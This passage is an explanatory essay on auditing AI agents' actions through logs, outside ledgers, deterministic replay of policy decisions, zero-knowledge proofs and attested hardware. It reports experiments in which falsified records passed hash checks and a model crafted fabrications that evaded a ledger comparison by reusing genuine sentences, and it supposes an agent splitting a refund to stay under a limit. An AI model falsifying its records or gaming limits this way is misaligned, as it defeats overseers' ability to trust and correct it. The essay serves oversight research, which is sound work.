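With templates, every auditor gets the same answer. But in practice, people often read an agent's log themselves or give it to a language model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. It studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a language model and its tools and that record each run.

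The researchers began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgements, citing the file and line for each, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. Their agreement with the model fell just short of the target the researchers had set, so the paper draws no conclusions from those other findings.

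In the main experiment, five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production systems, and six come from a standard set of software problems. The readers were three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and groups of volunteers. With each record, the models also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, which the researchers supplied rather than the harness.

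The readers were good at identifying the fault. Claude did so in 91 percent of runs, Gemini in 74 percent and DeepSeek in 81 percent, but none exceeded 17 percent when given only the final code. Five people, deciding by majority, identified it in 11 of the 14 tasks. The models' scores may be a little too high, since human graders marked a sample of the answers more strictly than the grading models had.

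The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then traced each quotation to its writer. By that rule, 69 percent of Claude's quotations rested on something other than the agent's words, against 41 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for DeepSeek. Going by the models' own labels, these shares were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. Even the rule was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22 percent of quotations came from material written outside the harness, all of which was test output and code changes that the researchers had supplied.

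Dai and colleagues then made copies of 115 records and changed one thing in each, by removing an entry, inventing one or rewriting one. In some, a failing test became a passing one. Readers saw each altered copy and each original separately and judged whether someone had tampered with it:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
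| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. Even Claude's false-alarm rate would be a problem where tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, Claude would raise about ten false alarms for every alteration it caught. However, the researchers had revised their method of altering records until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one no more often than chance. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to notice.

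The 28 planted falsehoods that Zhao cites come from a separate test of a harness called aider. Dai and colleagues gave aider a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the record left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because each record was already false when the program computed the record's fingerprints.

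Readers did little better with the missing replies. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude said no to 7 of the 14 records with a reply missing, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek said no to 8 of the 14 with a reply missing and to 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 invented sentences when asked the same question, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An auditor who reads a log to find out why a refund went through is also asking what happened in the run.

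### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Zhao's proof shows that an auditor needs a record from outside the audited system, and the experiments in *Hearsay* give some idea of how much such a record helps. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger that the harness could not write to. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. A program then compared the harness's own log with this ledger. An event missing from the log was a possible omission, and a log entry with no match in the ledger was a possible invention or rewrite.

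In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before producing any records from the 84 runs, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them for real gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

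An earlier test is less clear. The comparison reported 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. It flagged one clean record after they read the records and added exceptions. The GPT-5.5 test matters more because the researchers could not adjust its rules to fit the records.

In one test, a model received the rules and the ledger and was asked to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A one-line fix, which let each ledger entry match only once, stopped every attempt in the next round but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

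A ledger of messages cannot expose a false result if the harness sends the model the same false result that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false result. But the ledger had also logged the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. For a refund, the payment service's record serves the same purpose as the exit code, because it comes from the system where the action took effect.

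Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it. To test for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

Simply giving the model readers the ledger did not help them. In the main set of runs, how often they named the fault changed by two points or less. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, because the program did that.

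All of these runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The tests checked whether a record was faithful, not whether a policy permitted the action, and a record that matches its ledger perfectly can still lack the order's age.

### The Horizon case

The British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system developed by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office pursued the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters based on faulty Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

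In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a group of 555 subpostmasters challenged the Horizon system in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that an entry they inserted could look like the branch's own.

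Horizon's audit data, a stored copy of branch transactions, could show what the system had recorded under a branch's name. If an inserted entry carried the branch's own identifiers, it would look like ordinary counter business. The audit data alone could not establish whether the subpostmaster had keyed in the entry, a bug had produced it or Fujitsu had added it. Proving that nobody had changed the stored copy would not have settled this, because an unchanged copy would still contain the misleading entry. An investigator would have needed other evidence, such as Fujitsu's records of known faults and of its support staff's work, or a bank's record of the same transaction.

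Green, Donnelly and colleagues, who represented the subpostmasters, emphasize in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) how much the case depended on careful evidence from experts and witnesses.

The name in an AI agent's log entry identifies the account that the system associated with the action. If a support engineer can issue refunds through the agent's account, those refunds will appear in the log under the agent's name. To tell who acted, the reader needs to know who else could have used the account.

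### What only a log reader would notice

Suppose a customer returns goods worth 1,350 dollars and the agent pays three refunds of 450 dollars, each within version 12's limit. An auditor who reruns the three decisions gets "allow" three times. A reader of the log might notice that the refunds went to one customer within a minute and ask whether the agent had split a payment to stay under the limit. Version 12 has no condition about other refunds, so a record limited to the three facts it uses would not need to name the customer.

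The best argument for keeping and reading logs is that a reader can follow up something nobody foresaw, whereas whoever writes a rule has to decide beforehand which facts matter. Dai and colleagues discovered SWE-agent's missing replies while comparing untouched records with their ledger. Fabbri and LeFevre noticed that many of the accesses they could not explain came from departments such as radiology and pharmacy, which serve the whole hospital. They asked for those departments' records and could then explain many more. Their groups also placed some medical students with the psychiatric staff because the students were on rotation there that week, which the department codes did not show.

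*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues for looking well beyond the individual decision. Its approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. A court generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. For example, it checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, so the court often has to judge the process from other evidence.

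Cobbe and colleagues think the same breadth of review would suit automated decisions anywhere, though they do not propose to hold private companies to these legal standards. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and describe the records each stage could leave. For the refund agent, these records might show what rerunning version 12 would not, such as who chose the 500-dollar limit and why, how the company tested the agent, and what happened to customers it refused. If the policy sends some cases to a person, the records might also show that this person approves every request within two seconds.

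They focus on systems that use machine learning, and argue in part that explaining a model is not enough to hold anyone accountable, because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions behind its design. They also insist on records of what happens during use, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. For example, if staff stopped checking the fraud flag in June, only a log can show it, because the company's manual may still state that they check it every morning.

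Cobbe and colleagues want companies to select records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to review them, rather than record everything. They warn that reviewers can miss what matters in a mass of material, and that an incomplete record can mislead them about where the problem lies. If a company logs its agent's actions in detail but not its managers' instructions, for example, an investigator may blame the agent for a policy that a manager imposed.

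A company that selects records in advance again has to guess what a future auditor will ask, which is part of the difficulty that logs are supposed to avoid. A wrong guess does less harm when the log is broad than when it records only three facts. But a company that stores every customer's messages in case they someday explain a refund also accumulates personal information that could leak or attract police interest.

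## Reproducing a decision from frozen inputs

A company that only wants to show later that version 12 permitted a refund can save much less than a broad log. It needs the proposed action, the policy and the facts that the policy used, in a form that lets someone run the rule again. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a design for a decision point that every action of an AI agent must pass through, treats a decision as a function of those three things:

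$$d = \text{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

Here $A$ is the action in a standard form, $P$ is the policy version, $S$ is the set of facts the policy consults, and $d$ is the verdict: allow, deny or "ask a person". If the rule is deterministic, anyone who has the three inputs can check the verdict months later without involving the agent or its language model.

### Saving and rerunning the refund

Agents word the same request in different ways. One run may give the refund tool the customer first, and another may start with the amount. A policy applied to the raw requests might allow one wording and refuse the other. In Fatmi's design, a program therefore converts each request to a standard form before it reaches the decision point. The program puts the fields in a fixed order, fills in defaults, replaces synonyms such as "prod" and "production" with one term, and discards the model's explanation for the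 action.

The result depends on this program's version and its list of synonyms. Updating either may change the standard form produced from the same raw request, so the company should save the standard form itself. Saving the raw request too lets an auditor check the conversion. In Fatmi's worked example, three versions of a request to send an email become identical after the program drops an empty field and a space at the end of the message. Dropping the space is harmless, but dropping the currency would make a refund of 450 Canadian dollars identical to one of 450 US dollars.

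The system then collects the facts, evaluates the policy and saves everything together. For order 7316, the record might look like this:

```
A   refund 450.00 USD, order 7316
P   refunds, version 12
S   order placed       12 May 2026
    time of decision   2 June 2026, 14:32:06
    fraud flag         false
d   allow
```

The record stores two dates rather than a calculated age of 21 days, so a rerun repeats both the day count and the comparison with 30. An auditor who doubts the count can do it by hand. The program's time zone may also matter, because an order placed just before midnight in New York is dated the next day in London.

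To reproduce the decision in December, an auditor loads version 12, gives it the saved time instead of the current one, and passes in the saved action and facts. The amount does not exceed 500 dollars, 12 May to 2 June is 21 days, and the flag is false. The program returns "allow", which matches the record. The auditor can then change one value at a time:

| Change to the saved values | Verdict |
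|---|---|
| None | Allow |
| Order placed on 4 May (29 days old) | Allow |
| Order placed on 22 April (41 days old) | Deny |
| Fraud flag set to true | Deny |
| Amount of 500 dollars | Allow |
| Amount of 501 dollars | Deny |

These reruns show which facts the verdict depended on and how close the refund came to a limit. They also test whether the program uses the saved facts. If the auditor sets the fraud flag to true and still gets "allow", the program may be ignoring those facts, and the earlier match would then be little evidence that the rerun reproduced the decision.

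### Inputs that change after the decision

The clock is the simplest input that changes. A policy may also query other systems, such as a fraud service that holds data about the customer. If the policy makes that call while it runs, a rerun repeats it and gets today's answer. A company can avoid this by collecting all the answers before the evaluation starts, or by recording each answer as it arrives.

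Fatmi recommends that the system add outside information to $S$ before the policy is evaluated, and that the program evaluating it not use the network or look anything up. This can require many reads. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that approves changes to cloud servers after reading from sources such as inventory, incident and ownership records. It makes a median of nine reads per proposed change, and 17 at the 95th percentile. The saved record has to contain what those reads returned, even if an answer was wrong, because the rule used only those results.

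Some facts are checked only after the verdict. In the same prototype, an approval to shut down a server can require that the server no longer receives traffic, which the software checks just before acting. Recomputing the original verdict does not repeat that check, so the system has to save the check's result separately.

Fatmi treats a person's approval as one more fact. Suppose the policy returned "ask a person" for any refund over 300 dollars. When a manager approved one, the system would add the approval to $S$ and evaluate the policy again. A later rerun would show that the policy allowed the refund once the manager had approved it, but could not reproduce the manager's judgement.

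Open Policy Agent policies can read the clock, generate random numbers and call web services while they run. An optional setting adds the results of these calls to the decision log, so a replay program can use the saved results instead of calling again. Without this setting, even a log with the full request and the policy version may not be enough to reproduce a decision that depended on a web service.

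Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, avoids the problem by having no functions that read the clock or call a service. The application has to pass in the time and any other facts with the request, so it already holds everything it needs to save.

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) extends this idea to places without a working network, such as disaster zones. Every fact relevant to identity or permission travels as a signed statement, and two people who check the same statements with the same trusted signers must get the same result, whenever and wherever they check. For the refund, the order system would sign the order date and the fraud team would sign the flag. The saved statements would be the frozen inputs, and the signatures would show who had supplied them. But withdrawing a statement also takes a signed statement, and a checker that never receives the withdrawal will rely on the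 old one. If the fraud team cleared a customer on Monday and withdrew the clearance on Tuesday, an agent that presented only Monday's statement on Wednesday could still get its refund, and rerunning the decision from the saved statements would give the same result.

### What the company has to store

Fatmi's standard record of a decision has seven fields: a sequence number, a fingerprint of the action, the policy version, a fingerprint of the facts, the verdict, the time, and the fingerprint of the previous record. Replay, as Fatmi defines it, starts by finding the action, policy and facts that the fingerprints and version number refer to, so it is impossible unless someone has kept them. Yet Fatmi says that replay "requires no external data beyond the record itself", and treats keeping the full objects as an option, "for convenience".

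Suppose the auditor has only a fingerprint of $S$. If the company supplies a copy showing an order date of 12 May and a fraud flag of false, the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed it by computing its fingerprint and comparing the two. Without a copy, the auditor has no inputs to run version 12 on. With so few facts, the auditor might find the right values by trying every plausible date with each setting of the flag, so a bare fingerprint hides simple facts poorly. Guessing becomes hopeless once $S$ includes a customer's history or readings from several systems.

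Elsewhere in the paper, Fatmi's list of what an outside verifier needs includes either a snapshot of the facts or a fingerprint of that snapshot. A company that kept only the fingerprint would meet this requirement but couldn't rerun any decisions.

Fingerprints take up much less space than the facts themselves. Fatmi's benchmark uses 64 kilobytes of facts per decision by default, or 64 gigabytes for a million decisions, while a million SHA-256 fingerprints take up 32 megabytes. He and Yu's prototype for cloud servers keeps the snapshot inside the record, although the record may refer to larger items stored elsewhere. Its median complete record is 11.2 kilobytes, or about 11 gigabytes for a million decisions. He and Yu describe replay as checking the decision again under its recorded inputs, which does not require rebuilding the outside world as it was. Version 12 needs only a few short values,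 so saving the facts for refunds takes negligible space.

The company also has to keep the text of each policy version and the program that interprets it, because two programs can produce different decisions from the same text. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, ran into this problem when trying to express Cedar's policies in another system. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does, whereas Chernov's system originally allowed everything that no rule refused. If version 12 consisted of a single "permit" policy that didn't match a 600-dollar refund, Cedar would refuse the refund, while a program with the opposite default would allow it.

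Cedar also returns the identifiers of the policies that determined each verdict. For an allowed request, these are the matching "permit" policies. For a refused one, they are the matching "forbid" policies, or none if the request failed because nothing permitted it. Saving these identifiers makes the comparison stricter. Suppose the refund policy also had a "permit" rule for long-standing customers. A rerun might return "allow" under that rule when the original decision had relied on the order's age. Although the verdicts matched, the auditor would see different identifiers and know that some input was different.

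### Rerunning under the old policy or a new one

An auditor who reruns the refund under version 12 is checking a past decision. Suppose the company later issues version 13, which lowers the limit to 400 dollars. Rerunning the same refund under version 13 gives "deny". This shows only what the new policy would have done with that request, so it doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake in June.

Fatmi uses "replay" for both and allows the facts to change along with the policy, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the auditor used version 13 and today's fraud flag, a refusal could come from the lower limit or from something the customer did in August. Keeping the June facts and changing only the policy isolates the effect of the new limit.

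Before putting a stricter policy into force, a company can use hypothetical reruns to count how many of last year's refunds the policy would have refused. But a company that saves only the facts its current policy uses may be unable to test its next policy this way, even though it can audit its past decisions. For example, if version 13 allowed refunds only for damaged goods, the records made under version 12 would not show which orders qualified.

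The new policy would also have changed later events. Suppose version 13 lowers the limit to 400 dollars and adds a daily maximum of 1,000 dollars per customer, and the company happened to save each customer's running total. Under version 12, one customer received refunds of 450, 450 and 300 dollars on the same day. If the company reruns only the third refund, version 13 refuses it, because the saved total is 900 dollars and another 300 would exceed the daily maximum. But version 13 would have refused the first two refunds for exceeding 400 dollars, so the total would have been zero and the 300-dollar refund would have gone through. The company therefore has to rerun the decisions in order and update the total as it goes. Even then, it cannot know whether the agent would have responded to the first refusal by asking for 400 dollars instead.

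### What the experiments tested

He and Yu (2026) report in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, which predates their work on server approvals, that a separate script reproduced all 7,500 decisions it checked from saved records. Their system evaluates an agent's proposals with Open Policy Agent and then checks whether the agent's stated reason fits the measured state of the servers. They tested it on 10,000 simulated cloud operations. It allowed all 7,500 routine ones, whose records the script later checked, and blocked all 2,500 unsafe ones.

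The script did not rerun any of the 2,500 refusals, so a script that answered "allow" to everything would have matched all 7,500 verdicts. Chernov's results also show how a one-sided sample can make a system look better than it is. Chernov's prototype agreed with Cedar's own program on 78 of 81 requests, but 71 of those 78 were refusals, which a system that refuses by default gets right automatically. The prototype agreed on seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed.

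It is also unclear whether He and Yu's script evaluated the policy again. They define a successful replay as recovering the action the system executed, which their record already contains. Their formula includes only a fingerprint of the facts in the record, but they describe the facts themselves as preserved. Either the prototype saved more than the formula specifies, or the script did less than a full rerun.

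If the script did run the policy again, we should expect a perfect score. He and Yu prove that replay must succeed if the evaluation is deterministic and the saved context is complete, among other assumptions. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the system stored everything the policy needed. It doesn't test whether the policy is good, since a policy that refunded every customer who asked would also reproduce 7,500 times out of 7,500.

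In Fatmi's determinism test, 10,000 inputs produced one fingerprint, which shows that the conversion to standard form was consistent but does not test the verdict. In another experiment, Fatmi varied the agent's wording while keeping the action, policy and facts fixed, and reports that all the verdicts agreed, but gives no number. Fatmi also reran past actions under a stricter policy and found that some verdicts changed from allow to deny. The paper defines a rate for such changes but does not report one. It does include a small example of the control that He and Yu's test lacked. Rerunning an email request with the same inputs gives "ask a person" again, while tightening the policy or changing a fact gives "deny".

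Chernov compared a decision record with an ordinary log. Brain API, the system in question, receives a goal, considers several ways of achieving it, removes those that the policies forbid and chooses among the rest. The comparison was with admission control, in which a checker accepts or rejects one proposal and logs the result. Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

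| Auditor's question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that met the policy? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

The decision record scored an average of 6.0 and the log 2.0. Three of the four questions that could not be answered from the log are about choosing among options. An admission checker receives only one option, so those three questions would hardly arise for a refund agent that makes a single proposal. None of the six questions covers which facts made an allowed action permissible, which is what the finance department wants to know about order 7316.

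The last question is the closest to reproduction, and Chernov's program derived all 10 decisions again. However, it did so by picking the highest-ranked option that had passed in the saved policy results, without rerunning the policies. In the refund case, an auditor would similarly read that the amount, the order age and the fraud flag had each passed, and conclude that the verdict should be "allow". If the original program had wrongly passed a 41-day-old order, this check would not detect the error.

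The prototype's records would not always contain enough to rerun a decision in full. Chernov specifies that a decision record should include a snapshot of the context, but the prototype does not save one. It records policy versions only in its explanations of why it rejected an option, so a decision with no rejections would apparently have no policy version. Chernov discloses both gaps in a diagram that compares one saved record with the specification.

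All these researchers tested systems they had built themselves, but Chernov also used policies and expected verdicts written by other people, taking the policies from a public Kubernetes library. In the first run, the prototype agreed with the library on 37 of 42 cases. The other five all involved exemptions, which its rule language could not express properly. After Chernov extended the language, the prototype agreed on all 42 cases, 19 of them admissions and 23 refusals. Rerunning the first version on its own saved inputs would have reproduced the five wrong verdicts along with the 37 right ones.

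### Whether execution logs could do the same job

Fatmi claims that no function could recover the verdict for every action from execution logs alone, even perfect ones, because they record what happened and not what the decision point decided. If a log shows that a refund went out, the policy may have permitted it, there may have been no policy covering it, a person may have approved it, or the enforcement point may have failed. The log entry looks the same in all four cases. A refused action has no effect, so it leaves no entry.

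This is correct for the refund's one-line log entry, and it follows from Fatmi's definition of a log as a record of effects. In the comparison behind the claim, the logging system recorded each tool's inputs and outputs after the action had finished, but not the policy or the facts. But a program can also log the evaluation itself, including refusals. If an entry contains the action, the policy version, the facts and the verdict, an auditor can rerun the decision from it, and it is a decision record whatever the company calls it. Open Policy Agent calls such records "decision logs".

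Fatmi nearly concedes this by writing that logging could meet the requirements only if it captured the standard action and the system had a mandatory decision point. All that remains of the claim is the good advice to save the inputs at the time of the decision.

Even without saved inputs, an auditor who has reconstructed the facts from other systems can run version 12 on them. If the reconstruction is right, the result would show what the policy permitted. It would not show what the decision point returned that day, because a failed enforcement point could have let the money go out after a refusal.

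### Where rerunning beats reading

Two auditors who rerun version 12 on the same inputs get the same verdict, whereas the readers in the *Hearsay* experiments differed widely in how many altered records they caught.

Rerunning is also fast enough to cover every decision a company has saved. One worker in Fatmi's benchmark processed 7,800 actions a minute on a desktop-class computer, including converting them to standard form and writing records. At that rate, a million decisions would take a little over two hours. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about four working years, so an auditor reads a sample and may miss the few decisions that went wrong.

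Reproduction is most useful when the new verdict differs from the recorded one. Suppose the deployment log shows that version 12 was in force on 2 June, but the company had briefly gone back to version 11, which allowed refunds for 60 days, and nobody logged the change. The saved record for one refund names version 12 and shows a 41-day-old order with the verdict "allow". A person reading thousands of entries could easily miss it. A rerun under version 12 returns "deny", so the auditor knows that the record and the rule cannot both be right. The cause might be a missing input, a fault in the program or an edited record, but the auditor can test the most likely explanation, that version 11 was running, by applying that version to the same facts. If it returns "allow" for this refund and for every other mismatch from the same afternoon, the auditor has good evidence of an unlogged change.

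## Checking a decision when its inputs or rules are secret

To rerun the refund on order 7316, an auditor needs the customer's data and the text of version 12, which the company may be unwilling or legally unable to hand over. If customers learned the exact limits, some would make claims just inside them, such as 499 dollars on day 29. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of tax cheats, who would change their returns if they knew which signs of evasion the tax authority looks for. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools may make them easy to circumvent.

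Publishing the rule would also leave a customer unsure whether the company had applied it to her. Kroll and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check this without seeing the rule or the data.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Since outsiders could guess the refund's few simple facts from a bare fingerprint, the company mixes the facts, $m$, with a long random value, $r$, before computing it:

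$$c = \text{commit}(m, r)$$

Nobody can work out $m$ from $c$, and the company cannot find different contents that fit the same $c$. The company opens the envelope by revealing $m$ and $r$.

As before, let $A$ be the proposed action, $P$ the policy, $S$ the facts and $d$ the verdict. For the refund, the scheme would run as follows:

1. In January, before it knows who will ask for refunds, the company publishes $c_P$, a commitment to version 12, in a place that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
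2. On 2 June it decides on order 7316 and publishes $c_x$, a commitment to the action and the facts, and $c_d$, a commitment to the verdict. It opens $c_d$ for the customer, who can confirm that it contains "allow".
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement without learning anything beyond its truth. The statement is that the company knows the contents of all three envelopes, and that $\text{Eval}(A, P, S) = d$.
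4. Anyone can check the proof against the three commitments. If every refund decision uses the same $c_P$, the company has applied the same rule to everyone.

If someone later disputes the refund, a court can order the company to open the commitments. Without the proof, the company could have published a fake commitment that it couldn't open, and nobody would find out until the court ordered the company to open it.

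*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how software produces such proofs. The software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications, encodes the steps in a polynomial and commits to it. The checker then asks for the polynomial's value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail this check. A hash function can replace the checker's random choices, so the company can publish a single proof that anyone can check later.

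The company can also prove facts about a rule it keeps secret. For instance, to show that a customer's gender made no difference, its program could evaluate the request twice, with the gender switched the second time, and prove that the decisions matched.

Each proof must be tied to one particular request. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) use a public statement that identifies the agent and the policy version and includes commitments to the request and its context, a time, and a single-use number. Without that number, an agent could reuse Monday's proof on Tuesday and collect another 450 dollars. Their prototype does not yet include the commitment to the context. They also stress that proof that an action was authorized does not show that it was carried out.

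*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to secret surveillance. In its system, judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they acted consistently. The researchers found the method efficient enough for the whole US federal judiciary.

### What procedural regularity covers

Kroll and colleagues designed their scheme to establish procedural regularity, which means that an authority announces a set of rules and applies them consistently to every decision. The authority must fix the rules before it knows whom the decisions will affect. Others must be able to reproduce each decision from the rules and the inputs. If the process needs random numbers, no interested party may control them.

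The last condition matters for the US State Department's lottery for 50,000 visas a year. Its software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, even with the source code and the full list of applicants. Kroll and colleagues suggest having the program calculate all its random numbers from a single publicly chosen one. The department could then prove that its committed software, run on the committed applications, had picked the announced winners.

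But the department could add invented applicants to the list and give any places they won to people it chose. The proof would still be valid, because it covers whatever list the department committed to. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is technically difficult, and point to research on secure voting for methods.

Procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. It also does not guarantee that the software matches the written policy, so Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to examine the committed code. After that, the commitment shows whether the company is still using the code the overseers approved. This would have been useful in elections, where many jurisdictions have replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates.

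### False accusations

Kroll's 2015 dissertation set out the detailed protocol and informally analysed whether the authority could cheat. Later researchers found that anyone subject to a decision could also cheat, by falsely accusing the authority. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) repaired the protocol so that an outsider can tell which side is at fault.

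Suppose a customer enters an order date of 22 April on a refund form, and the company refuses the refund because the order is 41 days old. The customer later claims the form said 12 May. In the repaired protocol, the customer sends the date with a signed commitment to it, and the company publishes that commitment in a public log with its proof. The customer's claim fails because 12 May does not match the commitment. The company cannot substitute a different date because it cannot forge the customer's signature. The company also signs its answer, so the customer cannot invent one.

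A journalist or a court could apply the judging procedure to the log and the complaint. Künnemann and colleagues used a program to verify that the procedure correctly identifies the party at fault. The verification took 97 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for a second repair that is closer to Kroll's original design.

If the log or the complaint fails a check, the judge still needs help from someone who can apply the secret policy to determine whether the result was correct. A court could perhaps get this help by ordering the company to open its commitments. The company can stall by never publishing a valid proof, which leaves the customer with no completed decision to challenge. Künnemann and colleagues left out random choices, so their verification does not cover lotteries.

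### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the operating system and the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the loaded code and settings. It signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Sending the signed measurement to someone elsewhere is called remote attestation.

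Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using it when a public agency has a language model give preliminary scores to grant applications. A panel of people makes the final decision. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and guide it had declared.

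For each application, the system would produce a bundle containing the model's output, a timestamp, the processor's report, and fingerprints of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output. The program would sign the bundle with a key that it created inside the protected area for that session.

An auditor can then make five checks without seeing the scoring guide:

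1. The processor's signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates.
2. The measurement matches a public list of approved versions, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy.
3. The output matches its fingerprint.
4. The original file matches the one in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

The auditor doesn't have to rerun anything because the processor measured the program when it started, and only that running copy had the key that signed the output. With a rerun, the auditor would still have to infer that the same program ran in June. If the company's decision point had run in a protected area, with the policy included in the measurement, the unlogged return to version 11 would have produced a different measurement, and the auditor would have seen the mismatch without testing any refunds.

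Before each file enters the protected area, the agency removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model. None of the five checks shows that the cleaned text came from the original file. To confirm that, an auditor would have to rerun the cleaning step and compare fingerprints.

The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer to protect the chip's keys, the processor's built-in software to isolate the program, the service that checks the reports, and whoever maintains the list of approved versions. Bicakci recommends that an independent party maintain the list, since an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. Even then, a matching measurement establishes only that the approved program ran, so a biased scoring guide would pass all five checks.

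Hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can also support a single fact within a larger decision. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes an agent that calculates a drug dose. The result counts towards the verdict only if the agent submits either kind of proof that it used approved code. A company could treat a fraud score from a secret formula in the same way.

### Storing a proof of permission

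Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008) argue in *Evidence-based Audit* that the component that grants access may be complicated and faulty, so its decision is weak evidence that the rules allowed an action. They therefore require the program that wants access to supply a logical proof that the rules permit it. An earlier project used this technique, called proof-carrying authorization, to let people open office doors with proofs built by their smartphones.

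Put into words, a proof for the refund might look like this:

```
1  company:       a refund of up to 500 USD is permitted if the order
                  system states an age under 30 days and the fraud
                  team states that there is no flag
2  order system:  order 7316 is 21 days old
3  fraud team:    this customer has no flag
4  from 1 to 3:   a refund of 450 USD on order 7316 is permitted
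```

The company, the order system and the fraud team each sign their own statement, and line 4 follows logically from those statements. A small program called the kernel sits between the agent and the payment service. It accepts only requests with a valid proof, stores each proof in the log and carries out the requested action. It then adds a signed receipt with the action's input and result.

Months later, an auditor can check the stored proof line by line. It doesn't matter how the agent found the proof or how reliable the search software was, because a faulty search cannot make an invalid proof valid. The auditor has to trust only the kernel, which is the program that checks the proofs and signatures, though the signers can still be wrong about the facts.

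A proof may contain statements that it does not need. In an example from Vaughan and colleagues, a proof includes signatures from two people, B and C. Simplifying it removes C's signature, so the permission depended only on B's request. They prove that simplification always finishes and gives the same result however it is done. If a manager had needlessly approved the 450-dollar refund, an auditor could simplify the proof to show that the refund did not depend on that approval. The unneeded signature might still be worth investigating as a sign of a software fault.

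Stored proofs also expose bad rules. In another example, an administrator mistakenly writes a rule that lets anyone with permission to read and append to a file also change its existing contents. The system would accept proofs that use this rule, but anyone who exploited it would leave a record of how they did it.

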